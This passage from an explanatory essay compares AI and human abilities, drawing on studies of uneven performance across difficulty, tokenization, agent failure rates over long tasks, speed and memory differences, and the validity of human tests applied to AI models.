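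| Transforms | Rework some information, such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order | Length of the text and how much of it has to change | 730 |

To compare the families, the researchers asked people how likely others were to fail and used the replies to convert each measure to a scale from 0 to 100. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, "ngiotuq" scores 50 and a jumbled "acknowledgements" scores 97. These scores are expected failure rates, not actual ones, and most participants were not experts. Each model then answered every item in 15 phrasings, producing about 4.2 million answers.

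As intuition suggests, all the models got fewer answers right as items became harder for people, and the correlations were high except for BLOOM on addition. But the models also failed on some of the easiest items. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even at the lowest difficulty level. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly on medium and hard items, with no clear improvement on easy ones. It was nearly perfect only on the easier science questions.

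Difficulty concordance measures whether a user could find a range of difficulty in which a model's answers can be trusted. For example, two models might be tested on ten levels of difficulty. Model A gets everything right on the five easiest levels and nothing right on the other five. Model B gets 95% right on the easiest level, 85% on the next, and so on down to 5% on the hardest. Both average 50% and do worse on harder items, but a user knows which answers to trust only with A, which has perfect concordance. The real models were more like B. Those that developers had trained to follow instructions were right more often than the raw models but were less concordant.

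The newer models also almost never declined to answer. Early models often gave useless responses that were easy to spot as non-answers, whereas later ones gave plausible wrong answers. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to check the models' answers, they found a safe zone, where the models made few errors and people missed few of them, only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Answers to both are simple to verify.

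These results seem to conflict with those of Dreyfuss and Raux, who found that ChatGPT failed about a fifth of school mathematics problems at every level of difficulty. Both teams tested versions of GPT-3.5. The most likely explanation is that Zhou and colleagues used a much wider range of difficulty, including 100-digit sums that no school would set. A trend that is clear across a wide range may not show within a narrow one. If this is right, human difficulty will help someone decide between a trivial task and an enormous one, but not between two ordinary tasks, which is the more common decision.

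Zhou and colleagues left out models that use tools or write out long reasoning, and the leading systems now do both. A model that can run code can easily add 100-digit numbers. The study's percentages are therefore out of date, but newer models still make mistakes on things that most people find easy, as the car wash question showed. Spelling, which the anagrams tested, shows more clearly how such mistakes arise.

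### Words without letters

Around 2023, people discovered that chatbots often couldn't count the r's in "strawberry". A child who can read finds this easy because the letters are on the page. A language model's input is first split into tokens, which might be "str", "aw" and "berry", and each token is replaced with a number. The number for "berry" doesn't show that the token contains two r's. To answer correctly, the model has to have learned each token's spelling from its training text, recall it, and count the r's across the tokens. People would also struggle if they saw only three numbers and had to remember the spelling that each one stood for.

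Models averaged about 50% on *CharBench* (2025), a set of tests on the characters in words, and the best model, GPT-4o, scored about 71%. Counting letters was the easiest task, and the models did worse at finding where a letter first or last appears in a word. People find these tasks about equally trivial, so tasks that are equally easy for people can differ in difficulty for AI. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), small open models were still close to guessing. Versions of Gemma and Qwen mostly gave the same count, typically one, whatever the word.

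The leading models have since learned to answer the strawberry question. But according to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), small changes to the question could still make ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini answer incorrectly in November 2025. Gemini got it wrong when the word had an extra r and the question included a distracting parenthesis. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the original question. The examples are screenshots the researchers picked from a few attempts, so they don't measure how often the models fail. But they do show that a correct answer to a famous question is weak evidence that a model has the skill the question is meant to test.

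Tokenization doesn't explain every spelling mistake. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), the average token covered 3.2 characters of English text but only 1.9 characters of a random string, because the tokenizer has no ready-made pieces for unfamiliar strings. These shorter tokens should make a made-up word easier for a model to spell out than a real one. But *Spelling Bee Embeddings* lists counting the r's in a made-up word among the questions that still caused trouble, so the difficulty seems to lie partly in the counting.

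### A pull towards probable answers

A person with a pencil and a key can decode a message whether or not it makes sense. A language model's training gives it a reason to do worse when the answer is an unlikely piece of text, since the training consists largely of predicting what text is likely. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used this reasoning to predict where models would fail before testing them. ("Autoregression" is the technical name for predicting each word from those before it.)

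One test used a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, it got 97% right if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't. When asked to count letters, it correctly answered 30 when there were 30, but also answered 30 when there were 29. The number 30 appears much more often in writing than 29.

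GPT-4 also did better on common tasks than on rare ones. Shifting each letter 13 places along the alphabet is a well-known way of hiding spoilers online, and it appears over 100 times more often on the internet than a shift of 12, though a person would find the two equally tedious to decode. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but when the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". It could also multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it made mistakes when multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

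A simplified calculation shows how the probability of an answer can override correct working. Suppose the model's work on the cipher favours the right answer over a rival by 20 to 1, and the model also weighs each answer by how common it is in text. If both are equally common, it gives the right answer 20 times out of 21, or 95% of the time. If the rival is 100 times more common, the same work on the cipher leaves odds of 20 to 100, and the model gives the right answer 17% of the time. People make similar mistakes, for instance when they read past a misprint, but they can mostly avoid them by going letter by letter.

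Reasoning models can also work letter by letter, which helps. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), McCoy and colleagues repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The model did about equally well on the common and rare versions of most tasks, but its accuracy on the ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

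When o1 made almost no mistakes, the effect sometimes appeared in how much reasoning it wrote. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but wrote far more reasoning for the second letters. When the researchers made the sorting task harder by starting every word with the letter i, o1 again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. Models have improved a lot since 2024, so these tests may well be too easy for them now. The o1 results suggest that the effect is more likely to appear near the limit of what a model can do, where users are least able to check the answer.

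### Wording, and mistakes that every copy makes

Irrelevant details can make a model do worse on simple arithmetic problems. Suppose Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. He has 190 kiwis, since small kiwis still count. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes how researchers at Apple added remarks like the one about the small kiwis to school problems, and found that every model they tested did substantially worse. This is plausibly because nearly every number in a school problem is meant to be used, so a system that has learned from such problems will tend to use the five. Schoolchildren make this mistake too, but it is odd that a system with a gold-medal score in a mathematics olympiad might make it.

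The essay uses "jagged intelligence" for this mixture of excellent results on some problems and surprising failures on similar ones. An AI with a jagged profile has strengths and weaknesses that don't consistently follow the human order of difficulty. The Yale Review goes further and claims that skills predict each other in people but not in AI. That claim is too strong, because nearly all the models that Zhou and colleagues tested did worse on items that are harder for people, and a model with uneven abilities can still show this overall trend.

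Copies of an AI model are also more likely than different people to make the same mistakes. If three doctors each misdiagnose 5% of patients and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of them will be wrong about a given patient only 0.7% of the time. Three copies of a model with a 5% error rate have the same parameters, the numbers set during training. If the mistakes come from those parameters, the copies will be wrong about the same patients, and a hospital that goes with the majority will still be wrong 5% of the time.

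Real models fall somewhere in between. They choose each token partly by chance, so the same model can pass the car wash question on one try and fail it on the next. But runs of the same model still seem to share a large part of their errors. METR, a research organisation, times people on software and other tasks, then runs AI agents several times on the same tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which an agent's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Asking again will catch a chance error but usually not one the model makes consistently. People also share mistakes, especially if they trained together, but they aren't copies of one another, as runs of the same model are.

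### A hundred steps in a row

A worker who gets 99% of steps right sounds reliable. If a task has 100 steps and every one must go right, the chance of finishing it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In general, with accuracy p per step and n steps:

P(success) = p^n

If a system gets each step right with probability p, its chance of completing a task falls to 50% at ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points lets the system do tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relation to argue that progress that looks slow on short questions can be very fast on long tasks.

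The formula assumes that every step is equally risky and that one mistake ruins the whole task, which is rarely true of human work. A cook who forgets the salt can taste the soup and add some. If a worker makes a mistake in 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and the chance of finishing 100 steps is about 90%. This depends on the mistake being detectable. A programmer whose program crashes can fix it and try again, but someone who sends a payment to the wrong account may not get the chance to correct it.

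Agents can also escape in this way, for example by running their code and reading the error message. In the experiments in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, models sometimes corrected their mistakes, though their accuracy per step also varied. So the 37% applies to an agent that never checks its work, or whose mistakes look like successes.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, asked whether the simple formula nevertheless fits real agents, using METR's data on how often agents succeed at tasks that take people different amounts of time. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning its chance of failing in the next minute of a task, measured in human working time, is the same however far it has got. Each agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it will complete a quarter of two-hour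 tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour ones.

If this account is right, tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time should be about 0.32 times as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had tested at the time, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough to the prediction, given the noise.

People did better on long tasks than they would have if their chance of failing at each moment were constant. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. Ord compares the second figure with a predicted 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives of an hour and a half, so the prediction should be 0.4%, and the gap is larger than he thought. People might be better at recovering from their mistakes, or the gap might come from mixing people of different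 ability, because the most able people complete most of the long tasks that get finished.

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another researcher had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

P(success at length t) = exp(-(t/s)^k)

Here s sets how long the agent's tasks can be, and k sets the shape of the curve. A k of 1 gives Ord's constant hazard, and a k below 1 means the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. The next table shows what these values imply for three workers who each complete half of the one-hour tasks.

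| Shape of the curve | 6-minute task | 1-hour task | 4-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 (constant hazard) | 93% | 50% | 6% |
| k = 0.6 (typical agent) | 84% | 50% | 20% |
| k = 0.37 (people) | 74% | 50% | 31% |

Zhao shows that the curve can't establish whether agents become less likely to fail as they settle into a task, though less than people do. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of the tasks and ten hours on the other half. It will complete about 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks. The hazard is constant on each task, but the success rate barely falls in the second hour because nearly all the successes at one hour were on the tasks that suit the agent. Ord had warned about this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

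Repeated runs can avoid the problem. If the hazard is constant, a model is exactly as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as to complete a comparable two-hour task once. If the hazard falls, completing the two-hour task should be more likely, because the model is less likely to fail in the second hour than in the first. Zhao made this sort of comparison with METR's data and found no clear sign of a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's first data release, completing the longer task once was less likely than completing the shorter one twice, as would be expected if the hazard rises.

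The rise is much less certain than the failure to find a fall. In METR's second release, the rise disappeared when Zhao used only tasks where METR had measured people's times instead of estimating them. Even a real rise could mean that tasks get harder for the agent faster than they get longer for people. The method also depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, including that a two-hour task is like a longer version of a one-hour task. Someone would have to give agents the same task at several lengths to settle the matter.

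Ord's half-life is therefore still a rough rule for tasks about as long as those METR measured. It shouldn't be used to work out when an agent will be 99% reliable, because the two curves that fit the data about equally well give task lengths that differ by a factor of 20 at that level of reliability. Ord now calls such figures deeply uncertain.

### Gaps that close

The ARC-AGI tests consist of tasks chosen to be easy for people and hard for AI. François Chollet published the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of these games.

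When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Such a large rise in about six months suggests that the March score was not a sign of some deep inability.

The September figure, 62.7%, comes from the foundation's standard harness, and the foundation treats it as the one to compare with earlier figures. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the context window. The difference suggests that much of the remaining gap was due to an auxiliary factor rather than an inability to work out the games.

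The scores come from games that the foundation doesn't publish, so developers couldn't simply have trained their models on the answers, as they may have done with "strawberry". But they knew what sort of test it was and had good reason to prepare for it. Developers work on the gaps that tests like ARC-AGI expose, so these gaps may close faster than ones nobody has identified. The series is also a selected sample in Narayanan's sense, because its designers looked for tasks where people beat machines. Its history shows that a gap can close quickly, but it doesn't show how many other gaps remain.

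### What it costs to misplace the boundary

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) measured what happens when people misjudge which tasks an AI can do. In the study, 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group did realistic work, some with GPT-4 and some without. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, such as coming up with ideas for a new shoe, consultants who used it completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% higher.

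The researchers also set a task that seemed like ordinary consulting work but that GPT-4 would get wrong. The consultants had to advise a company using a spreadsheet and some interviews, and details in the interviews changed what the figures appeared to show. Using GPT-4 made the consultants less likely to get the right answer. About 84% of those who worked without AI got it right, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used GPT-4.

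Since the researchers chose the second task so that GPT-4 would fail at it, the result shows how much harm a misjudgement does, but not how often people make one. It also doesn't show that AI did more harm than good overall. A firm whose work was mostly like the first 18 tasks would have gained a lot even if its consultants used GPT-4 for everything. It would have gained more if they could have recognised the exceptions, but they couldn't have done so from how hard the work was for a consultant.

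GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might solve the spreadsheet case. A consultant who learned in 2023 not to use AI for such work could now be wrongly avoiding it for tasks it can do.

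## How do differences in speed and memory mislead?

People who imagine an AI system working at a human pace underestimate how much it can produce, while those who know how fast it writes often expect whole projects to finish sooner than they will. Comparisons with human memory can also mislead in both directions. A person who knows the terms of an obscure treaty will almost certainly remember a conversation from this morning, but a language model that can state those terms may have no access to the conversation.

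### A book in 24 minutes

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, estimated from 190 studies that adults read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average. At that speed, a 100,000-word document, about as long as a novel, takes seven hours to read without a break. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so they would need about 5.5 to 9.5 hours.

Typing the whole document would take much longer. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) reports an average of 52 words a minute among about 169,000 volunteers, and at that speed the document would take 32 hours. The volunteers came from a typing-test website and only copied short sentences, so anyone who also had to think of the words would need far longer.

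English text has roughly four tokens for every three words, so the document is about 133,000 tokens long. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, measured Claude Fable 5 at about 91 tokens a second. At that rate the model would write the document in 24 minutes, about 80 times as fast as the average typist could copy it.

A model that writes quickly may still take a long time to answer, because it may have to write a great deal first. On AA-Briefcase, one of Artificial Analysis's own tests, Fable 5 wrote about 139,000 tokens per task. Artificial Analysis estimated that each task would take around 28.5 minutes, including about three minutes running tools. Someone who knew only the model's token rate might have expected a one-page answer within ten seconds.

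Reading speed is harder to compare, because a model processes its input tokens largely in parallel. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which adapts tests of human abilities to AI, defines reading speed as the rate of reading "with full comprehension". It suggests measuring how long a model takes to start answering after a prompt of 100,000 tokens, but a model could start quickly and still get questions about the text wrong.

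The wait also grows differently with length than human reading time, which roughly doubles when a text is twice as long. In the standard design, a language model compares each token with every earlier one, so 10,000 tokens make about 50 million pairs and 100,000 tokens make about 5 billion. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the wait for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models grew more steeply as prompts got longer, as one would expect from the number of comparisons. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 behaved very differently, so a single machine reading rate would be misleading even among the leading models.

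These figures apply to text. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that human senses take in about a billion bits a second, while behaviour produces only about ten. Critics of that estimate reply that the low figure seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which handles much more information. If they are right, a person crossing a rocky beach processes far more information than one typing a letter, and the 80-fold gap in writing speed is no guide to how soon a robot could cross the beach.

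### Time, copies and effort

When one person works on a job for eight hours, the elapsed time and the total effort are both eight hours. For an AI system, we have to separate how long each step takes, how many copies work at once, and how much work they do in total. A manager can also add people to a project, but has to find and brief them. Extra copies of a model are available almost immediately, and they all start with the same training.

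Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. In May 2026 he used Claude to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many kinds of memory error (Sumner 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). The translation took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once at the peak. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do it by hand.

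In calendar time, Claude was about 33 times as fast. Total effort is much harder to compare. The copies produced 690 million output tokens, which would take a single copy about 2,100 hours at 91 tokens a second. But they also spent time waiting, for instance while tests ran. If all 64 had been busy around the clock for 11 days, the total would be nearly 17,000 hours. Three engineers working 2,000 hours each would put in 6,000. So it isn't clear that the copies needed fewer hours of work than people would have, and most of the gain in speed may have come from running many of them day and night. Even at the peak of about 1,300 lines a minute, each copy averaged only about 20, counting the copies that only reviewed.

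Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun. The year of human work is his estimate, since nobody did the port by hand. Willison (2026) independently confirmed that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code now ships with the Rust version, but not how long the work took.

The same distinction affects how we should read a result in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Claude agents and two human researchers worked on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. If the researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents had ten times as much working time. We don't know how much of the gap the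 researchers would have closed in 800 hours. People also chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

METR showed in 2024 that even the ranking of people and machines can depend on the time allowed. Its RE-Bench tests gave human experts and AI agents the same seven problems in machine-learning research. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the people. With eight hours the people were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over separate attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agent. Those agents made fast early progress and then gained much less from extra time. Anyone who had seen only the two-hour results would have overestimated how they would do on longer work. (The time horizons that METR reports are lengths of human working time, so they don't show how long the AI took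 either.)

The agents tested in RE-Bench are now old, and newer ones can beat a day of human work on at least some problems of this kind. Anthropic tests each new Claude model on making a small training program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

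Anthropic ran this single test on its own models, and it warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The result also doesn't mean that Mythos Preview did 13 times as much as the researcher, because speedups multiply. Three fourfold speedups in a row make code 64 times as fast. But later improvements are usually harder to find, and a person given three times as long might never reach that speed.

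### Why faster writing doesn't bring equally fast results

Speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the other parts allow. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

overall speedup = 1/((1 - p) + p/s)

Suppose writing code takes half of a programmer's time and becomes 80 times as fast. The whole job then goes 1.98 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, the job would go only twice as fast.

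*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm that tried to double its output with AI. The firm's technology chief set the target in June 2025, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that colleagues normally review. The developers reached the target only in the tenth month, even though AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests by the end. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with use.

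The twofold figure doesn't establish a natural limit, and its match with the made-up example should be treated as a coincidence. Pull requests are a rough measure of useful work, and the developers chose when to start using AI. The firm also paid for unlimited use of the tools, so the researchers expect a smaller effect at an average company. Even so, an estimate of the firm's speed based on how fast the models work would have been far off.

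Much of the extra work fell on reviewers. Each handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and a growing share of their reviews were approvals without a comment. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more changes than human review did. Yet the developers didn't have to undo or repair merged changes any more often than before. Perhaps the automated reviewers made up for the lost attention, or perhaps the human reviewers had never caught many serious faults. Some faults may also take longer to surface than the study lasted.

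How much human review slows development is therefore partly a choice. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute between people who see human review as the obstacle to faster development and people who want humans to stay accountable at every step. One firm, StrongDM, tells its agents that people must not review code. Anthropic also reports that human review has become a bottleneck. It estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which human engineers had let through.

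The Bun project avoided much of this delay because it already had an unusually good way of checking the result. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the copies translated all the files in about two days, though none of the code worked at that point. Most of the remaining time went on fixing about 16,000 compilation errors and then test failures. Bun's test suite makes over a million checks, and it worked unchanged on the Rust version because it was written in a third language. Without it, small errors could have accumulated undetected throughout the translation. Gergely adds that such a project needs an engineer who knows the code very well and a willingness to spend a lot (about $165,000 at list prices in this case).

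Other copies of Claude also reviewed every line and caught many bugs. But they missed 19 known faults, mostly where code looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Shared blind spots may be one reason, though a human reviewer could easily miss such faults too. The team has since fixed all 19.

Extra copies also help only when the work can be divided. The 1,448 files could go to different copies, but the tests couldn't run until the program compiled. If 10 hours of a 100-hour job have to happen in sequence, 64 workers will need at least 11.4 hours, and any number of workers will need at least 10. The copies can also interfere with each other. Two minutes into the full translation, some were running commands that disrupted the others' unfinished work.

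Some feedback takes time, however fast an AI writes. Anthropic points out, for example, that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Someone impressed by the speed of the text will probably expect too much when each step has to wait for a slow experiment or a careful human decision. But people will probably underestimate what AI can do in a week if the job splits into many parts and the results can be checked quickly and reliably.

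### Weights, window and notes

A language model can draw on information from three places. Training stores knowledge in the weights, the model's internal numbers. The context window contains the text of the current session. Notes outside the model, such as files, have to enter the window before the model can use them.

Models can state many obscure facts because their weights are trained on far more text than a person could read. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compares the training text of several models with the roughly 30,000 words a day that a child is exposed to. A small version of Meta's Llama 3.2 trained on about 9 trillion tokens, which a child would need more than 800,000 years to encounter. A fact that few people ever come across may appear in that text hundreds of times. But training doesn't store each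 document word for word, so a model may get the outline of a rare event right and its date wrong. People may expect the model to remember everything equally well, because knowing obscure facts suggests long study and a good memory in a person.

The context window, by contrast, contains the exact text. Epoch AI gives its maximum size as 1.05 million tokens for GPT-5.6 and 1 million for Claude. A million tokens is about 750,000 words. An average reader would need more than 50 hours to read that many, and nobody could then recite them. If we judged by human memory, we would greatly underestimate how much text a model can have available at once.

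We might then overestimate how well it uses that text. A model picks out relevant parts of its input with a mechanism called attention. This gives each token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token i = exp(score of i)/sum of exp(score) over all tokens

Suppose the token containing the detail we need has an attention score of 8, while every other token scores 0. Since exp(8) is about 2,981 and exp(0) is 1, the important token gets 75% of the weight among 1,000 others (2,981 out of 3,981), but only about 3% among 100,000 others. This shows how a detail can get lost even though every word is available. It isn't an estimate of how often real models fail, because they apply attention many times and can learn to separate relevant from irrelevant text much more sharply.

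Extra text can make a model's answers worse well before the window is full. In the experiment with the car wash question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from always right to mostly wrong when a helpful prompt became part of a longer set of instructions. Window size is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will use a long document, which has to be tested separately. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* lists a test of long-context reasoning, AA-LCR, as one of the ten tests in the company's Intelligence Index. The kind of test also matters, because a model that can find one odd sentence in a long report may still fail to notice that a figure on page 10 contradicts one on page 300.

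A new session normally starts with an empty context window, apart from instructions and any notes the software loads. The model's weights haven't changed, so it can still describe an obscure treaty but not yesterday's discussion of it. In a person, this pattern of memory would be a sign of serious illness. Users who expect a model to remember their corrections will overestimate it unless the software saves those corrections and loads them into later sessions.

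Notes can make up for much of this. Before the translation began, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to convert Bun's code, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide. Another file recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Every copy could work from these files without having taken part in the discussion. When copies started disrupting each other's work, Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid the commands responsible. That one edit corrected every copy, which would be hard to do with 64 people. So someone who concludes from a chatbot's forgetfulness that it can't contribute to a long project may underestimate it.

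It is less certain how far such notes can replace learning. They help only if somebody has written down the right thing, and much of what an employee learns in a year is hard to put in a file. The Bun port is also only one successful project, and nobody repeated it without the notes for comparison.

A blank memory can even be useful, because it lets a model check its work without remembering its reasons for it, which a programmer can't choose to forget. The copies of the model that reviewed Bun's code saw the proposed changes but none of the reasoning behind them, and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong.

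### The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died

"The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" is a grammatical sentence, but most people have to read it several times. It means that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse died. Linguists call this structure centre embedding, because each clause sits in the middle of another. A reader has to remember all three nouns before reaching any of the verbs, and then match each verb to its noun in reverse order.

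Ziv and colleagues give the usual explanation, which goes back to Yngve (1960) and Miller and Chomsky (1963). English speakers have the competence to form sentences with clauses nested inside one another, but their working memory limits their performance. This explains why these sentences get harder with each added clause and why a pronoun in the innermost clause can make them easier. If the grammar forbade them, they should sound plainly wrong, like "John ate apple the".

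When a sentence puts three nouns before their verbs, a language model still has all the nouns in its context window when it reaches the verbs, so it doesn't need to hold them in mind as a reader does. Ziv and colleagues see no reason to think that more time or working memory would change how current models handle such sentences. This is probably too strong for models that write out their reasoning, since they could use the extra steps to pair each noun with its verb.

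A model may still do badly on nested sentences, because they are rare in ordinary writing or because it matches a verb to the wrong noun. This has to be tested, as Andrew Lampinen has done. But a model's success or failure isn't evidence about its memory in the way a person's would be. A person who could follow five levels of nesting by ear would have an exceptional memory, while a model that did so might only be using text it still had access to. If the model failed at two levels, we couldn't conclude that it had run out of memory.

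## What goes wrong when tests made for people are given to AI systems?

A test made for people measures the intended ability only if the test-taker approaches it as a person would. An AI system may score too low because it fails for a reason unrelated to that ability, or too high because it has seen the answers. In several well-known disputes, researchers largely agree on how the systems scored but disagree about whether the test was fair.

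### What a test assumes about the person taking it

A psychologist who gives someone a vocabulary test assumes that the person is trying, understands the instructions and hasn't seen the questions before. She also assumes that the person's abilities are related in roughly the same way as other people's, so that anyone who knows the words can easily do whatever else the test requires, such as reading the page. If these assumptions are true, the test has construct validity, which means it measures the ability it is meant to measure.

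Researchers check some of these assumptions when they test people. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked people whether various sentences were grammatical, and included some very easy ones, such as "The new door is red". They excluded 14 people who didn't get all the easy ones right, which left 80. They did not screen the three language models this way. A model that misunderstood the task would therefore have stayed in the results and lowered the average, even though a person who misunderstood it was excluded.

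An assumption can also fail in the model's favour. Repeating a list of digits read aloud tests short-term memory in a person but not in a language model, which still has the list in its context window.

### How a capable system can fail

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for overlooking the possibility that a model failed because of something other than a lack of the ability being tested. Researchers can make the same mistake with animals and children. An animal may fail the mirror test for self-recognition because it doesn't care about the mark on its face that the experimenter expects it to rub off. A bilingual child may do badly on a vocabulary test because words from their other language get in the way.

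For language models, they distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor, starting with extra demands that a task makes on top of the ability in question. Their main example comes from Hu and Frank (2024), who studied whether models are sensitive to grammar. One way to find out is to show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is the better sentence. But the model then has to judge sentences and report its judgement, as well as being sensitive to grammar. Hu and Frank compared this with a method that asks the model nothing. A language model gives every token a probability, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole sentence:

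P(sentence) = P(word 1) × P(word 2 | word 1) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × ...

Suppose that after "Every child" a model gives "has" a probability of 2% and "have" 0.05%, and that "studied" is equally likely after either. The grammatical sentence is then 40 times as probable, so the model passes, whatever it would answer if asked which sentence is grammatical. Hu and Frank found that comparing probabilities gave different results from asking the model, and often better ones. Millière and Rathkopf count something as an auxiliary demand only if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability being tested. Reporting a judgement about grammar seems to meet both conditions.

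A model may also fail a test because it lacks the computation it needs. Writing out reasoning helps models with problems that take several steps, but a model with more room to write is arguably doing a different task. Millière and Rathkopf therefore ran an experimental model by Geiping and colleagues (2025) that can repeat its internal processing as many times as the user chooses before it writes anything. They gave it a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. The model preferred "jars" for the blank after only a few repetitions, but preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. The question and the model stayed the same, so we can't conclude from the early failure that the model was unable to solve it.

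The last kind is interference inside the model. Nanda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock (9 + 5 = 2). The network developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier kept spoiling its results on new sums until later training removed the memorised answers. Millière and Rathkopf deny that an ability so easily disrupted is simply a fragile one, because researchers can isolate the working method from whatever interferes with it. Their argument is convincing for a small network that researchers have taken apart, but much harder to establish for a commercial chatbot. Millière and Rathkopf also warn that researchers can find a feature inside a network that contributes little to what the network does.

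Auxiliary factors still matter for the strongest models of 2026. GPT-6 Astra, for example, got very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 with two different harnesses. But changing the conditions to raise a score doesn't always make the test better. The published version of Millière and Rathkopf's paper defines competence by what a system can do under "fair testing conditions", a phrase that replaced "ideal conditions" in the preprint. The change is meant to rule out conditions where a system succeeds by luck, for instance because the right answers happen to be common tokens.

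### Nested sentences, with and without practice

In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", even though two other nouns come in between. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people tracked such agreement better than language models did when clauses were nested inside other clauses. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, Andrew Lampinen then noticed that the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no preparation. When he put a few examples in the prompt to make up for this, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any that had been tried on people.

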